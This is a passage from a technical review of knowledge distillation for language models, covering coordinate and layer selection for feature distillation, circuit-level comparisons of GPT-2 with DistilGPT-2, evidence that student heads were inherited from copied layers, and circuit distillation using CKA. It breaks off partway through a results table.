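It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right coordinates. In a separate comparison on the BERT pair, Flex-KD scored 90.80 with the correlation loss and 89.94 with ordinary squared error on the same kind of target. That difference is nearly as large as Flex-KD's advantage over output distillation. When Saadi and Wang ranked coordinates by activation size or by a more elaborate gradient method, the average results were similar, though plain gradients did best. They do not describe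 the obvious control, a student trained with the correlation loss on randomly chosen coordinates.

On five GLUE tasks, Flex-KD averaged 82.03 against 81.52 for output distillation, but it was slightly behind on two of the five.

### What an average does to a rare input

The score G is an average, so a coordinate that always matters a little can have a high score. Here is an invented example with two coordinates.

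| | Gradient | Average size, G |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate A | 0.05 on every input | 0.05 |
| Coordinate B | 10 on one input in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.01 |

Suppose the student has room for only one of two teacher activations, A and B. Flex-KD keeps A because it ranks activations by their average effect on the teacher's output, f. Changing A by 1 changes f by 0.05 on average, while changing B by 1 changes f by 0.01 on average. However, B matters on only one input in 1,000, and on that input changing it by 1 changes f by 10, which is 200 times the effect of A. B would outrank A only if it mattered this much on more than one input in 200.

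Averaging the squares of the gradients and taking the root would give B a score of 0.32 and leave A at 0.05, so B would be kept. With that rule, B would lose to A only if its input were rarer than one in 40,000. However, a few odd training examples could push useless coordinates up the ranking. No rule of this kind can help if the input is missing from the data used for ranking. For summarisation, Saadi and Wang ranked coordinates on 640 examples, and a sample that size has a 53% chance of containing no instance of a one-in-1,000 input. Different random samples selected mostly the same coordinates, with an overlap of 91.5% on one dataset and 96.3% on the other. This is reassuring about common inputs, but samples that all miss the same rare input will also agree.

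Keeping B might still not be enough. If B is also active only on its rare input, it would be constant in more than 99% of batches of eight, the size used on IMDB. A constant has no correlation with anything, so those batches would give the student no useful signal about B.

None of the paper's experiments tests this. The removal results can't settle it, because if a linear classifier reads the last hidden vector directly, as GPT-2 classifiers normally do, a two-class task makes the gradients of all coordinates grow and shrink together from one input to the next. The ranking then just sorts the classifier's weights by size, and no coordinate can behave like B. RTE, SST-2 and IMDB are all two-class tasks. A language model choosing among thousands of tokens can have coordinates like B, and so can earlier layers of a classifier. (A gradient ranking can also drop the directions that entropy neurons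 write to.)

The instruction-following experiment comes closest to testing students on unfamiliar data. Saadi and Wang trained students on one collection of instructions, Dolly, and tested them on Dolly and four other collections, this time combining Flex-KD with an output loss. They scored the students with ROUGE-L, which measures how much a model's answers overlap with reference answers. A 1.3-billion-parameter Llama student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 25.77, compared with 23.86 for the output loss alone. A 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student averaged 20.45 with Flex-KD and 20.34 without it. Because these scores are averages, a student that failed badly on one instruction in 1,000 would score almost the same as one that didn't.

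Ranking coordinates separately for each batch would give rare inputs more influence over the choice, at least in the batches that contain them. Saadi and Wang tried this and got results up to 8% worse than with a single ranking for the whole dataset. They suspect that the target shifted too much from batch to batch. So there may be a trade-off between a stable target, which helps the average score, and sensitivity to unusual inputs.

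### Weighting by variation

Zhao and colleagues use a different signal, how much each coordinate varies. In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values many times larger than the rest. Their method keeps the learned matrix and the squared error but multiplies each teacher coordinate's error by a weight:

wⱼ = (σⱼ / average σ)ᵖ

where σⱼ is the coordinate's standard deviation in the current batch and p is 0.5 or 1. No coordinate that varies at all gets a weight of zero, so this method plays coordinates down instead of dropping them.

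For the last layer of the BERT-base teacher, coordinate 308 got a weight of 8.42, and the next highest weight was 1.61. Coordinate 308 affects the loss even more than its weight alone would indicate, because squared errors are already larger for coordinates with larger values. Its standard deviation is 5.04, compared with about 0.58 for a typical coordinate. If the student gets both wrong by the same proportion, coordinate 308 adds about 650 times as much to the loss. Flex-KD's correlation loss would count the two equally if it kept both.

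When Zhao and colleagues zeroed four of these coordinates throughout T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, its average score fell by 14.7 percentage points. They also tried copying only some coordinates of BERT-base to a four-layer student, with an output loss and equal weights. On SST-2, copying the 5% of coordinates that varied most gave most of the benefit of copying all of them, while copying the 5% that varied least gave none.

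However, some of the coordinates that vary less are still needed. Zhao and colleagues zeroed 512 ordinary coordinates, half the width, in every layer of Flan-T5-Large, an instruction-tuned model with about 780 million parameters. The average score over four tasks fell from 86.05 to 49.68. Saadi and Wang had removed half of a similar-sized vector with little effect, but only on a single task and only from the last layer, after nearly all of the computation was done. Earlier layers may need information from coordinates that a classifier can do without at the end.

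The four-layer student, with 14.5 million parameters, averaged 80.9 on GLUE, compared with 85.0 for its 109-million-parameter teacher. The gap was much larger on CoLA, the GLUE task that tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, where the student scored 38.2 and the teacher 59.1. Small size explains only part of that gap, since Zhao and colleagues list a TinyBERT student with the same number of parameters that scored 50.8. Their own distillation experiments used models with at most 345 million parameters.

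A coordinate can vary a great deal without affecting the output, or vary little and still matter. Computing the weights separately for each batch may help with rare inputs. Suppose a coordinate has the value 10 on one input in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. Over the whole dataset its standard deviation is about 0.32, roughly half the average in the BERT layer above, so a fixed weight would make it count less than average. In a batch of 32 that contains the input, its standard deviation is about 1.7 and its weight is nearly 3. These figures are calculated from the formula, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on rare inputs.

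### Does it matter which layers the student matches?

Someone also has to choose the layers, and much of the recent evidence suggests that this choice matters less than one might expect. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, trained three-layer students of the 12-layer BERT-base and paired the layers in several ways, including backwards, so that the student's first layer had to match one of the teacher's last. These are the accuracies on MNLI, a larger task of the same kind as RTE, where the teacher scored 84.5:

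| Layers matched | Random starting weights | Weights copied from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| In order | 72.5 | 79.7 |
| In reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| Shuffled | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| All to the middle layer | 74.0 | 79.4 |

Matching layers in reverse worked nearly as well as matching them in order, so a student can gain from feature distillation without learning to compute things in the teacher's order. Yu and colleagues measured the angles between teacher layers as seen from the student's layer and found that they were mostly acute, which means any teacher layer pulls the student in roughly the same direction. Copying weights helped more than any matching did, as it had for DistilBERT.

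Matching did not always help. On one text-generation task, every kind of matching made randomly initialised students worse. Matching in order gave no benefit on MNLI for nine-layer students with copied weights, perhaps because they were already within half a point of their teacher.

Later work on language models mostly agrees. *DistillLens* (2026) distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a 120-million-parameter one and found that matching five layers beat matching none, whether they were the first five, the last five or five spread through the model. The spread-out layers did best. *MTA* (2026) got its best results for a pair of GPT-2 models from three layers on a fixed schedule, and adding more made the student worse. *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (2025) likewise found that using one layer worked slightly better than using three or five,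 although the depth of that layer made a difference.

The choice of layers seems to matter more when most of the student is trained without an output loss. Cooper and colleagues trained most of an image classifier on the teacher's features alone, and only the final classifier learned from the labels. With the usual choice of teacher layers, training failed to converge in 6 of 12 cases. They scored each layer by how well it separates the classes, how much variation it keeps within a class, and how compactly it does both. All 12 cases converged with the highest-scoring layers, and accuracy was up to 15% higher than with standard methods. Adding the output losses back made the choice of layer less important but also limited the gains. The standard layers without output losses still beat the new choice in two cases, so the scoring rule isn't optimal.

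Their convolutional teachers scored lower in the last few layers, which separate the classes more sharply but keep less variation within each class. Matching only the last layer, as Flex-KD does, may therefore be a drawback if the student will later need that variation. The vision transformer they tested showed no such decline, and they did not test language models.

All of these comparisons rely on average scores, and a choice that hardly affects one average can matter a great deal for another. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, studied a related choice in 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models. They replaced most of the teacher's attention layers with linear attention, a cheaper kind that compresses everything the model has read into a summary of fixed size, and had to decide which layers should keep full attention.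 On short commonsense questions, a student with a single full-attention layer came close to its teacher. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find information in a long text, both the number of full-attention layers and their positions mattered. These are the RULER scores when about a quarter of the layers kept full attention:

| How the researchers chose the layers | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
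| Evenly spaced | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| By how much removing each layer hurt the teacher's text prediction | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| By how much restoring each layer lowered the student's KL divergence | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Both importance scores are averages over general text, but one worked far better than the other. To compute the better one, Li and colleagues start with a student that has linear attention in every layer, restore full attention in one layer, train the student briefly and measure how closely its outputs match the teacher's. A layer gets a low score if linear attention can do its work equally well, however much the teacher relies on it. Li and colleagues also tried scoring layers by how closely the student's hidden states matched the teacher's, but the resulting Qwen student scored only 0.54.

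So an average can identify what a specialised ability needs if that ability affects the outputs often enough in the text used for scoring. Recalling something from earlier in a passage is useful in much ordinary text, but a behaviour that matters on one input in 1,000 would affect the same average much less.

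## Which parts of the teacher's computation are found in the student?

To tell whether a student reaches its answers the same way as its teacher, researchers have to identify which of the teacher's components do a task, then look for components in the student that do the same job. The most detailed comparisons use GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and DistilGPT-2 (82 million), both from 2019.

### Continuing a number sequence

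Haskins and Adams gave both models text such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", continued in the same pattern and cut off just before the next number. To predict that number, a model has to pick out the numbers from the other words and continue the count. The researchers measured the logit difference between the right number and the last number in the text. Over 100 examples, it averaged 6.12 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student. Both models can do the task, but a difference of 6.12 makes the right number about 450 times as probable as the wrong one, while a difference of 3.75 makes it only about 40 times as probable.

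To find each model's circuit, Haskins and Adams went through the layers backwards and then forwards, ablating one head or MLP at a time by replacing its activation with its average on corrupted prompts. They kept a component in the circuit if ablating it reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. As a check, they ablated everything outside the circuit, and both models kept about 80% of their logit difference. Ablating only the circuit reduced the logit difference to about −0.3 in both.

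The 20% threshold is relative to each model's own score, so a component had to account for about 1.2 logits to count in the teacher but only 0.75 in the student.

Three heads carry out the main steps in each model. L4H4 below means head 4 of layer 4, counting both from zero. The last two columns show the share of the logit difference lost when the head is removed. The brackets give the same loss in logits, calculated from the two averages above.

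| What the head does | Teacher | Student | Loss in teacher | Loss in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relates each number to earlier ones | L4H4 | L2H4 | 33% (2.0) | 88% (3.3) |
| Carries the numbers to the last token | L7H11 | L3H11 | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Finds the last number and promotes the next | L9H1 | L4H1 | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |
| Detects repeated items | L1H5 | None found | 28% (1.7) | – |

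Haskins and Adams paired the heads by inspecting their attention patterns, which leaves room for judgement, so they also tested what the heads do. In one test, they trained a linear classifier to read the whole number sequence from the residual stream at the last token. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 70% at the teacher's layer 7 and from 5% to 60% at the student's layer 3, the layers with the heads that carry the numbers to that token.

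The student's version of a head can still be more specialised than the teacher's. The researchers converted the output of the successor heads (L9H1 in the teacher and L4H1 in the student) into scores for tokens. The right next number was among the top five in 87% of examples for the teacher and 97% for the student. The teacher's head also put the number just given in its top five in 59% of examples, compared with only 4% for the student's.

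Some of the teacher's components had no counterpart in the student. One was L1H5, which earlier researchers had described as a detector of repeated items, although the classifier results suggested that it mostly records the previous number. Haskins and Adams think it may matter on too few tasks to be kept in a smaller model. Another was the MLP in layer 8, which pushes the teacher slightly towards repeating the last number. Ablating it raised the teacher's logit difference by 0.146, so they count its removal by distillation as an improvement.

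They also report that the student merged two of the teacher's MLPs into one. To compare two MLPs, they found the three main directions in which each one's activations vary, then averaged the absolute cosine similarities between the two sets of directions. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The student's MLP 4 scored 0.63 with the teacher's MLP 9 and 0.69 with its MLP 10. When they converted the residual stream into token scores, the right number also emerged at these layers in both models. This fits a merger, but it would also fit a student layer that resembles MLP 9 if the teacher's MLPs 9 and 10 resemble each other. Showing a merger would require separating what the two teacher MLPs contribute and finding both contributions in the student.

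The student kept a head for each main step but did not keep the whole ability. When the sequence was in words, such as "four, five, six, seven", the teacher still had a logit difference of 3.81. The student's was −1.64, so it scored repeating the last word above giving the correct next one.

### Does the student depend more on single heads?

Haskins and Adams conclude from losses like those in the table that the student concentrates its work in fewer components and has fewer backups. Their patching results suggest that the student lost one particular backup. When they patched in activations from an uncorrupted prompt, two heads in the teacher's layer 4 restored performance, L4H4 and L4H10, and they interpreted L4H10 as a backup for L4H4. In the student, only L2H4 stood out. One would expect this if output distillation rewards a head's contribution but never its backup, though this is a single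 case.

The percentages overstate how much the two models differ, because the student starts from a lower logit difference and the same drop in logits is therefore a larger share of it. Measured in logits, the heads that carry the numbers to the last token matter almost equally in both models, but the student's number-detecting head still matters about 60% more than the teacher's.

DistilGPT-2 also has half as many components as its teacher. If the computation were spread evenly across the components of each model, each component in the student would do twice as large a share. Haskins and Adams measured the average loss from ablating a single component in this pair and two others: BERT-base and DistilBERT (109 and 66 million parameters, from 2018 and 2019), and Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B (both from 2024).

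| Pair | Average loss in teacher | Average loss in student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT-base and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B | 0.8% | 2.2% |

The student's loss is between 2.6 and 4 times the teacher's, so the number of components probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for DistilGPT-2 runs from 6% to 19%.

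In the Llama pair, the conclusion depends on the cut-off for counting a component as critical. Eight of the student's components each lower its logit difference on number sequences by at least 20% when ablated, compared with two of the teacher's. With a cut-off of 10%, Haskins and Adams report 2.27% of the student's components as critical and 0.95% of the teacher's. Minitron has 528 heads and MLPs and its teacher has 1,056, so these percentages correspond to 12 and 10 components. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the counts are 10 and 7. At this cut-off, Minitron therefore has a few more critical components than its teacher. The percentages make the difference look bigger because Minitron has half as many components in total.

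None of this directly measures how the student handles unusual inputs. Haskins and Adams suspect that a model with few backups will also fail more easily when its inputs change, and they cite earlier evidence that distilled models do. But heads are not ablated in deployment, so linking the ablation results to these failures would require showing that unusual inputs disable particular heads and that the teacher's other heads then compensate.

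### One ability collapses and another survives

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, searched the same GPT-2 pair for two circuits that earlier researchers had mapped in the teacher. The first handles indirect object identification, or working out who receives something. After "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2, early attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, heads in layers 7 and 8 keep later heads from attending to "John", and "name movers" in layers 9 to 11 copy the remaining name to the output.

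On 1,000 such prompts, GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student is systematically wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that it may favour whichever name appears more often in the prompt, which is always the wrong one. Haskins and Adams found the same reversal on their own sample, with a logit difference of 3.26 for the teacher and −0.29 for the student.

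Faumi and Sumanathilaka then measured how much each layer pushed the output towards the right name. The teacher's layer 9 contributed 2.74 logits, and no layer of the student contributed more than 0.017. Some student heads had attention patterns that correlated with those of the teacher's name movers (0.78 in one case), but none attended selectively to the right name. A similar attention pattern across a whole sentence is therefore weak evidence that two heads do the same job.

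The second circuit handles comparisons between years. After "The war lasted from the year 1804 to the year 18", the model should give most of its probability to numbers above 04. GPT-2 gave them 0.855 and DistilGPT-2 0.750, which is 87.7% of the teacher's score. The teacher's most important head for the comparison is L9H1, and its attention pattern has an average correlation of 0.945 with that of the student's L4H1. Haskins and Adams had found the same pair of heads on number sequences.

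Perplexity alone would not have shown the difference between these tasks. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the teacher's perplexity was 33 and the student's was 49, which would lead a reader to expect the student to be somewhat worse at everything.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's six layers. They say the year comparison moved from the teacher's layer 9 to the student's layer 4, while the name circuit was too long to fit. This is plausible for a circuit with many successive steps, but both of the teacher's circuits use layers 9 to 11. They acknowledge that two circuits in one pair of models can't establish a general rule, and that they have not verified the full chain of steps in the student's year comparison.

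### Did the student learn these heads or inherit them?

The matched heads may have been in the student before distillation began. Hugging Face, the company that trained both DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2, published the script that it used to build its students' starting weights. The version in Hugging Face's *[distillation] big update w/ new weights* (2019) copies the teacher's token vectors, its output matrix and six complete layers:

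| Teacher layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student layer it becomes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

That version handles BERT and RoBERTa teachers. The evidence for DistilGPT-2 is less direct. Microsoft's copy of the model card describes a training procedure similar to DistilBERT's. Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that DistilGPT-2 started from every other teacher layer, which taken literally would mean layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

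The matching heads support the list in the script. On number sequences, the teacher's L4H4, L7H11 and L9H1 matched the student's L2H4, L3H11 and L4H1, respectively. All three student heads are in the layers where copying would have put them, and they have the same head numbers as their matches in the teacher. Head numbers are arbitrary, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads and reordering them doesn't affect the result, so nothing would lead a student that learned these functions from random weights to put them in the teacher's positions. If the three functions were placed at random among DistilGPT-2's 72 heads, the chance of all three landing in the expected positions would be about one in 370,000.

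The missing components also fit, since they are in layers 1 and 8, which are not on the list. This is weaker evidence, because the list leaves out half of the teacher's layers. Neither study uses copying to explain the heads it matched, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the similarity of the two models' earliest layers to it. The explanation for the matched heads is an inference from the published head numbers and Hugging Face's code.

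It also explains some matches that at first seem to contradict it. For the task with names, Haskins and Adams chose one teacher head for each function and looked for its nearest equivalent in the student.

| Function | Teacher head they chose | Student head they found | Teacher head that copying would put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | L4H11 | L2H11 | L4H11 |
| Finds an earlier occurrence (induction) | L5H5 | L3H10 | L7H10 |
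| Moves the right name to the output | L9H9 | L5H2 | L11H2 |
| Attends to duplicate tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L0H5 |

The first match fits exactly, and its attention pattern is almost identical in the two models. The second and third look wrong, because L5H5 is in a layer that was not on the list of layers and L9H9 should have become L4H9, but Haskins and Adams may have found what remains of different teacher heads with the same functions. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's list of the teacher's circuit includes L7H10 among the induction heads and L11H2 among the name movers. A student head picked at random would correspond to a listed induction head one time in 36, and to a listed name mover one time in 24. The fourth match has no such explanation in that list.

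The MLP similarities support the same conclusion. Two random directions in a space as wide as GPT-2's residual stream have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03 on average. A student trained from random weights would normally develop its own coordinate system, so its MLPs could score close to 0.03 even if they performed the same functions as the teacher's. Scores of 0.6 to 0.7 suggest that the two models share a coordinate system, which the student would get from copying the teacher's token vectors and layers. A loss on hidden states, like the one used to train DistilBERT, could also have helped align them.

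### Evidence against simple inheritance

DistilBERT's matches follow the copied layers much less closely, even though the script confirms which layers were copied. On number sequences, Haskins and Adams matched two heads in the teacher's layer 4 to heads in the student's layers 0 and 1, but the script copies layer 4 to the student's layer 2. They also matched the teacher's MLP 6, which the script does not copy, to the student's MLP 2, with a similarity of 0.84. Two other results do agree with the script. A head in the teacher's layer 1, which is not copied, had no counterpart in the student, and the teacher's MLP 11 matched the student's MLP 5, which was copied from it.

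The head matches between BERT and DistilBERT may be unreliable. Both models are poor at the task, with logit differences of 1.17 and 0.49, and their heads have less distinct functions. Ablating the number-detecting head reduced BERT's logit difference by 7% and eliminated DistilBERT's. The two heads may therefore have different functions, or the student may have reorganised its computation during training.

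A student can have activations very similar to its teacher's but hardly use them for the task. The final MLPs in this pair, the teacher's MLP 11 and the student's MLP 5, had a similarity of 0.93, but ablating them reduced the logit difference by 77% in the teacher and only 5% in the student.

Some GPT-2 results are also hard to interpret. In the year task, the teacher's L1H5 helps encode the first year, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the student's L1H5 has nearly as strong an effect. But if the script's list applies, the student's L1H5 started as a copy of the teacher's L2H5. In that case, either training gave it this role or the teacher's L2H5 can do something similar. Patching L2H5 in the teacher could show whether it can. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's automatic search also paired the teacher's name mover L11H2 with the student's L1H6 rather than its L5H2. The search covered only the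 20 student components with the largest direct effect on the output.

Copying the teacher's layers is not enough to preserve an ability. Of the 26 heads that Faumi and Sumanathilaka list for the name task, 15 are in the layers that the script would copy, including at least one of every type. Two of the main name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, would have become L4H6 and L4H9, yet the student cannot do the task. Removing six layers took out three of the five induction heads and two of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. The remaining name movers would have received unfamiliar inputs from the first training step, and training evidently did not restore the circuit.

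For the number task, by contrast, the three main heads and one of the two MLPs that compute the next number are in copied layers, as is the head for the year comparison. So the two outcomes may depend less on whether a circuit could fit into six layers than on how much of it happened to be in the six that Hugging Face chose. If this explanation is right, rather than Faumi and Sumanathilaka's, a student built from other layers should keep other circuits.

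It also affects how to read one of their tests. They looked for the early heads of the name circuit at the same layer numbers in both models, and found that patching them into the student had almost no effect. With copied layers, the student's counterpart to the teacher's L4H11 should be at L2H11, where Haskins and Adams found it. The test may therefore have examined the wrong heads, although the student does fail at the task. Elsewhere in the study, similarities were much higher between layers at the same relative depth than between layers with the same number. For attention patterns, the average was 0.89 when layers were matched by relative depth and 0.63 when they were matched by number.

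### What copied layers can do without a teacher

If the student's heads came from the layers it copied from the teacher, a model with the same copied layers should have them without any distillation. In *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021) built six-layer models from copied GPT-2 layers and continued ordinary language-model training, with no teacher. The version with layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 reached a perplexity of 44.5 on WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT-2. It trained for 49 hours, compared with 768 for DistilGPT-2. After further training on WikiText-103, DistilGPT-2 was slightly better, with a perplexity of 21.1 against 22.3.

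So copied layers and ordinary training are enough to reach about the same average quality. Models with the same average quality can still have different circuits, as the tasks with names and years show, and Li and colleagues did not examine their models' circuits. They also trained a version that started from copies of layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. After half of the training data, this version had a perplexity of 45.2, and the other version had 46.9.

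These two models would make a good test. The second never had the teacher's layers 7 and 9, which contain L7H11 and L9H1. If only the first model has heads that do the same jobs, inheritance explains most of what the circuit studies found. If both do, these functions can develop again during training, and the choice of layers matters less. A more direct check would be to compare the public weights of DistilGPT-2's layer 4 and GPT-2's layer 9. If layer 4 started as a copy of layer 9, it should still resemble that layer more than GPT-2's other layers.

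Even if the student inherited its successor head from the teacher, distillation may have altered it. The head promotes the previous number far less often in the student than in the teacher, so it changed during training. Measuring that change would require comparing the finished student with the six copied layers before training, and then with a model trained from the same layers without a teacher. Comparing only the teacher and the finished student combines the effects of removing layers, further training and imitation.

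Using larger models doesn't solve this problem by itself. Minitron-4B also started with half of its teacher's layers, which its developers chose by accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. It did slightly better than its teacher on number sequences, and in both models, ablating the MLP in layer 0 or layer 1 destroyed the ability. Haskins and Adams did not match individual heads in this pair. For all three pairs, they combined the similarity and importance of components into an alignment score, which was highest for the Llama pair. Inherited layers could raise that score too, since all three students come from methods that copy or prune the teacher's layers.

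A student can have features that its teacher lacks. Haskins and Adams describe a study by Baek and Tegmark (2025), who examined distilled reasoning models with sparse crosscoders. A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features, so a researcher can see which features both models use and which belong to only one. According to Haskins and Adams, distillation reshaped the models' features and led to specialised reasoning mechanisms. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that the distilled models had feature directions of their own. A circuit search that starts from the teacher and looks for matches would miss these features.

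### Does the student respond to the same cues?

Researchers can also compare a student with its teacher by testing what their answers depend on, without looking for particular heads. Suppose two image classifiers both recognise cows, one by their shape and the other by the grass behind them. They agree on ordinary photographs but disagree when someone moves the cow to a beach. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues) uses this kind of test to define when a student has received its teacher's knowledge. A mechanism here is the set of input properties that an answer depends on. Two models share a mechanism if changing the other properties leaves both models' answers unchanged.

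Their experiments, presented at a workshop in 2023, used small models and artificial data so that they could control every cue. In the main experiment, each image contained up to three cues to its class: a small photograph, a picture of a piece of clothing whose type was matched to the class by number, and a box of random pixels whose position indicated the class. The researchers varied the combination of cues separately in the teacher's training data, the distillation set and the test data. There were seven possible combinations for each, which gave 343 cases, and they ran each case with three random seeds. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18 image classifiers, so the student had as much capacity as the teacher. The student learned only from the teacher's output probabilities, with no correct labels.

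When both the teacher's data and the distillation set contained the box, students learned to read it almost perfectly but learned much less about the photograph. The teachers had the same bias towards the simplest cue. In this case, distillation did transfer the teacher's mechanism, including its reliance on a shortcut.

A student can also learn a cue that its teacher never learned. Suppose the teacher relies only on the box, and the distillation set contains both boxes and clothing. The student can then match all of the teacher's correct answers by using the clothing instead. Wu and colleagues observed this with ordinary distillation and call it secondary transfer. The output loss cannot prevent it, because both cues lead to the same probabilities on the distillation set.

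A second experiment measured how many examples it takes to tell two rules apart. The input was a string of bits, some of which specified a group of other bits in the string. The correct rule was to report whether that group had an odd or even number of ones. A much simpler rule, which used a few fixed bits, gave the same answer on a chosen share of the distillation set. The teacher had learned only the correct rule.

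Students learned the correct rule in every condition except the one where the simple rule worked on all the distillation examples. They needed more training when both rules worked on a larger share of the examples. This held for a plain MLP and for a small GPT-style transformer. A minority of examples on which the rules disagree can therefore be enough to transfer the teacher's mechanism, if training lasts long enough.

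### Matching more than the outputs

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of making the student depend on the same cues. The first, Jacobian matching, compares how the two models' outputs would respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of derivatives with one entry for every pairing of an output with an input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. The method adds this penalty to the usual loss:

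‖J_student(x) − J_teacher(x)‖²

If the teacher relies on the box and the student relies on the clothing, their outputs can agree exactly while their Jacobians differ, because changing the clothing's pixels barely changes the teacher's output but changes the student's a lot. The penalty can detect this difference on a single image, without any example where the two cues conflict. But it only detects differences in how the models respond to small changes around that image, and replacing one piece of clothing with another is a large change.

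In the image experiments the effect was small. Students became somewhat less likely to learn a cue found only in the distillation set. Their outputs moved closer to the teacher's when the two datasets had the same cues, but further away when the datasets differed. The benefit was clearer with the bit strings, where the plain network reached a given accuracy on the correct rule in fewer steps, though it still needed some examples where the simple rule failed.

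The second method, contrastive distillation, works on the last hidden layer. A small additional network receives one vector from the teacher and one from the student, and predicts whether they came from the same input. The student and this network are trained together to make that prediction accurate, so the student's vector must carry information about the teacher's. This brought the student's output probabilities closer to the teacher's than either of the other methods, for every combination of datasets. It also strongly suppressed the box when only one of the two datasets contained it.

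The students that matched the teacher more closely also trained more slowly. They often learned less about a misleading cue, even when the teacher used it and the distillation set contained it, so they were not simply copying the teacher's mechanisms more completely. On one variant of the image data, their accuracy was around 40% lower than with ordinary distillation. Wu and colleagues stopped all training after a fixed number of passes through the data and expect longer training to reduce the gap. They also warn that the effects of both methods vary with the dataset and the kind of data, so these results are weak evidence of how a large language model would respond.

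## Can a student be trained on one circuit of the teacher?

Ordinary distillation may not pass on the particular ability a trainer wants from a teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that DistilGPT-2 could still compare years but had lost the circuit for names, although nobody had planned that result. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) deliberately targeted one ability by training a small Llama model to imitate the attention heads that handle one task in a larger Llama. They left most of the student's weights unchanged. The student became better at that task than students distilled in the ordinary way. They tested each student only on the task it had trained for, so it is unknown whether the student became worse at anything else.

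The method needs the teacher's weights, a circuit that someone has mapped, and a student that can already do the task a little. Wadhwa and colleagues used two tasks. In entity tracking, a model reads which box each object is in and has to name the object in one of the boxes. After "The cup is in Box F, the map is in Box B. Box F contains the", the next word should be "cup". In the theory-of-mind task, a model reads a story in which a character may miss a change, such as someone moving her letter while she is out, and has to say what the character believes.

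The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 3 billion and 1 billion. For entity tracking, Wadhwa and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher on arithmetic, because earlier researchers had found that this strengthens the relevant circuit. For theory of mind, they first fine-tuned it on general instructions.

### How circuit distillation works

1. Find the teacher's circuit. For entity tracking, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that tests the connections between components. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly and worked back to the heads that feed them. For theory of mind, they tested heads individually and kept the ones that mattered most.
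2. Pair each relevant student head with a teacher head. To do this, they ablate each head in turn, record the model's score without it, and pair heads with the most similar ablation impact.
3. Measure how alike the paired heads' activations are, using centred kernel alignment (CKA).
4. Train the student with the loss below, updating only its circuit heads, which make up 11–15% of its attention heads.

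loss = cross-entropy on the teacher's answers + 0.5 × Σ (1 − CKA), summed over the pairs

The two models have their own coordinate systems, so subtracting one head's vector from the other's would be meaningless. CKA asks instead whether the two heads treat the same inputs as similar. Take m inputs, and let each row of X be the student head's output at the last token of one input. Y holds the teacher head's outputs in the same way. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the dot product for every pair of inputs, and

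HSIC(K, L) = trace(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The matrix H subtracts the averages. The trace multiplies the matching entries of the two centred tables and adds up the products. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The result runs from 0 to 1, and rotating one head's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

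Suppose each head outputs a single number, and the teacher's head gives 3, 3 and 0 on three prompts. A student head that gives 50, 50 and 20 has a CKA of 1 with it, because it also groups the first two prompts together. One that gives 50, 20 and 50 groups the wrong pair, and its CKA is 0.25. (With single numbers, CKA is just the squared correlation.)

A CKA score can't prove whether two heads do the same job. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), another survey, describes an experiment in which moving the activation for one input in one of two identical sets cut the CKA between them almost to zero, yet the classes stayed just as easy to separate. The researchers who ran it could also give several layers whatever CKA they chose while hardly changing what the model did. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicating a feature or stretching some features more than others also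 changes the score. CKA also depends on the inputs, so *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) warns against comparing its values across datasets.

### How much the students gained

These are the accuracies of the whole student after each kind of training:

| Training | Entity tracking, 3B | Entity tracking, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
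| None | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
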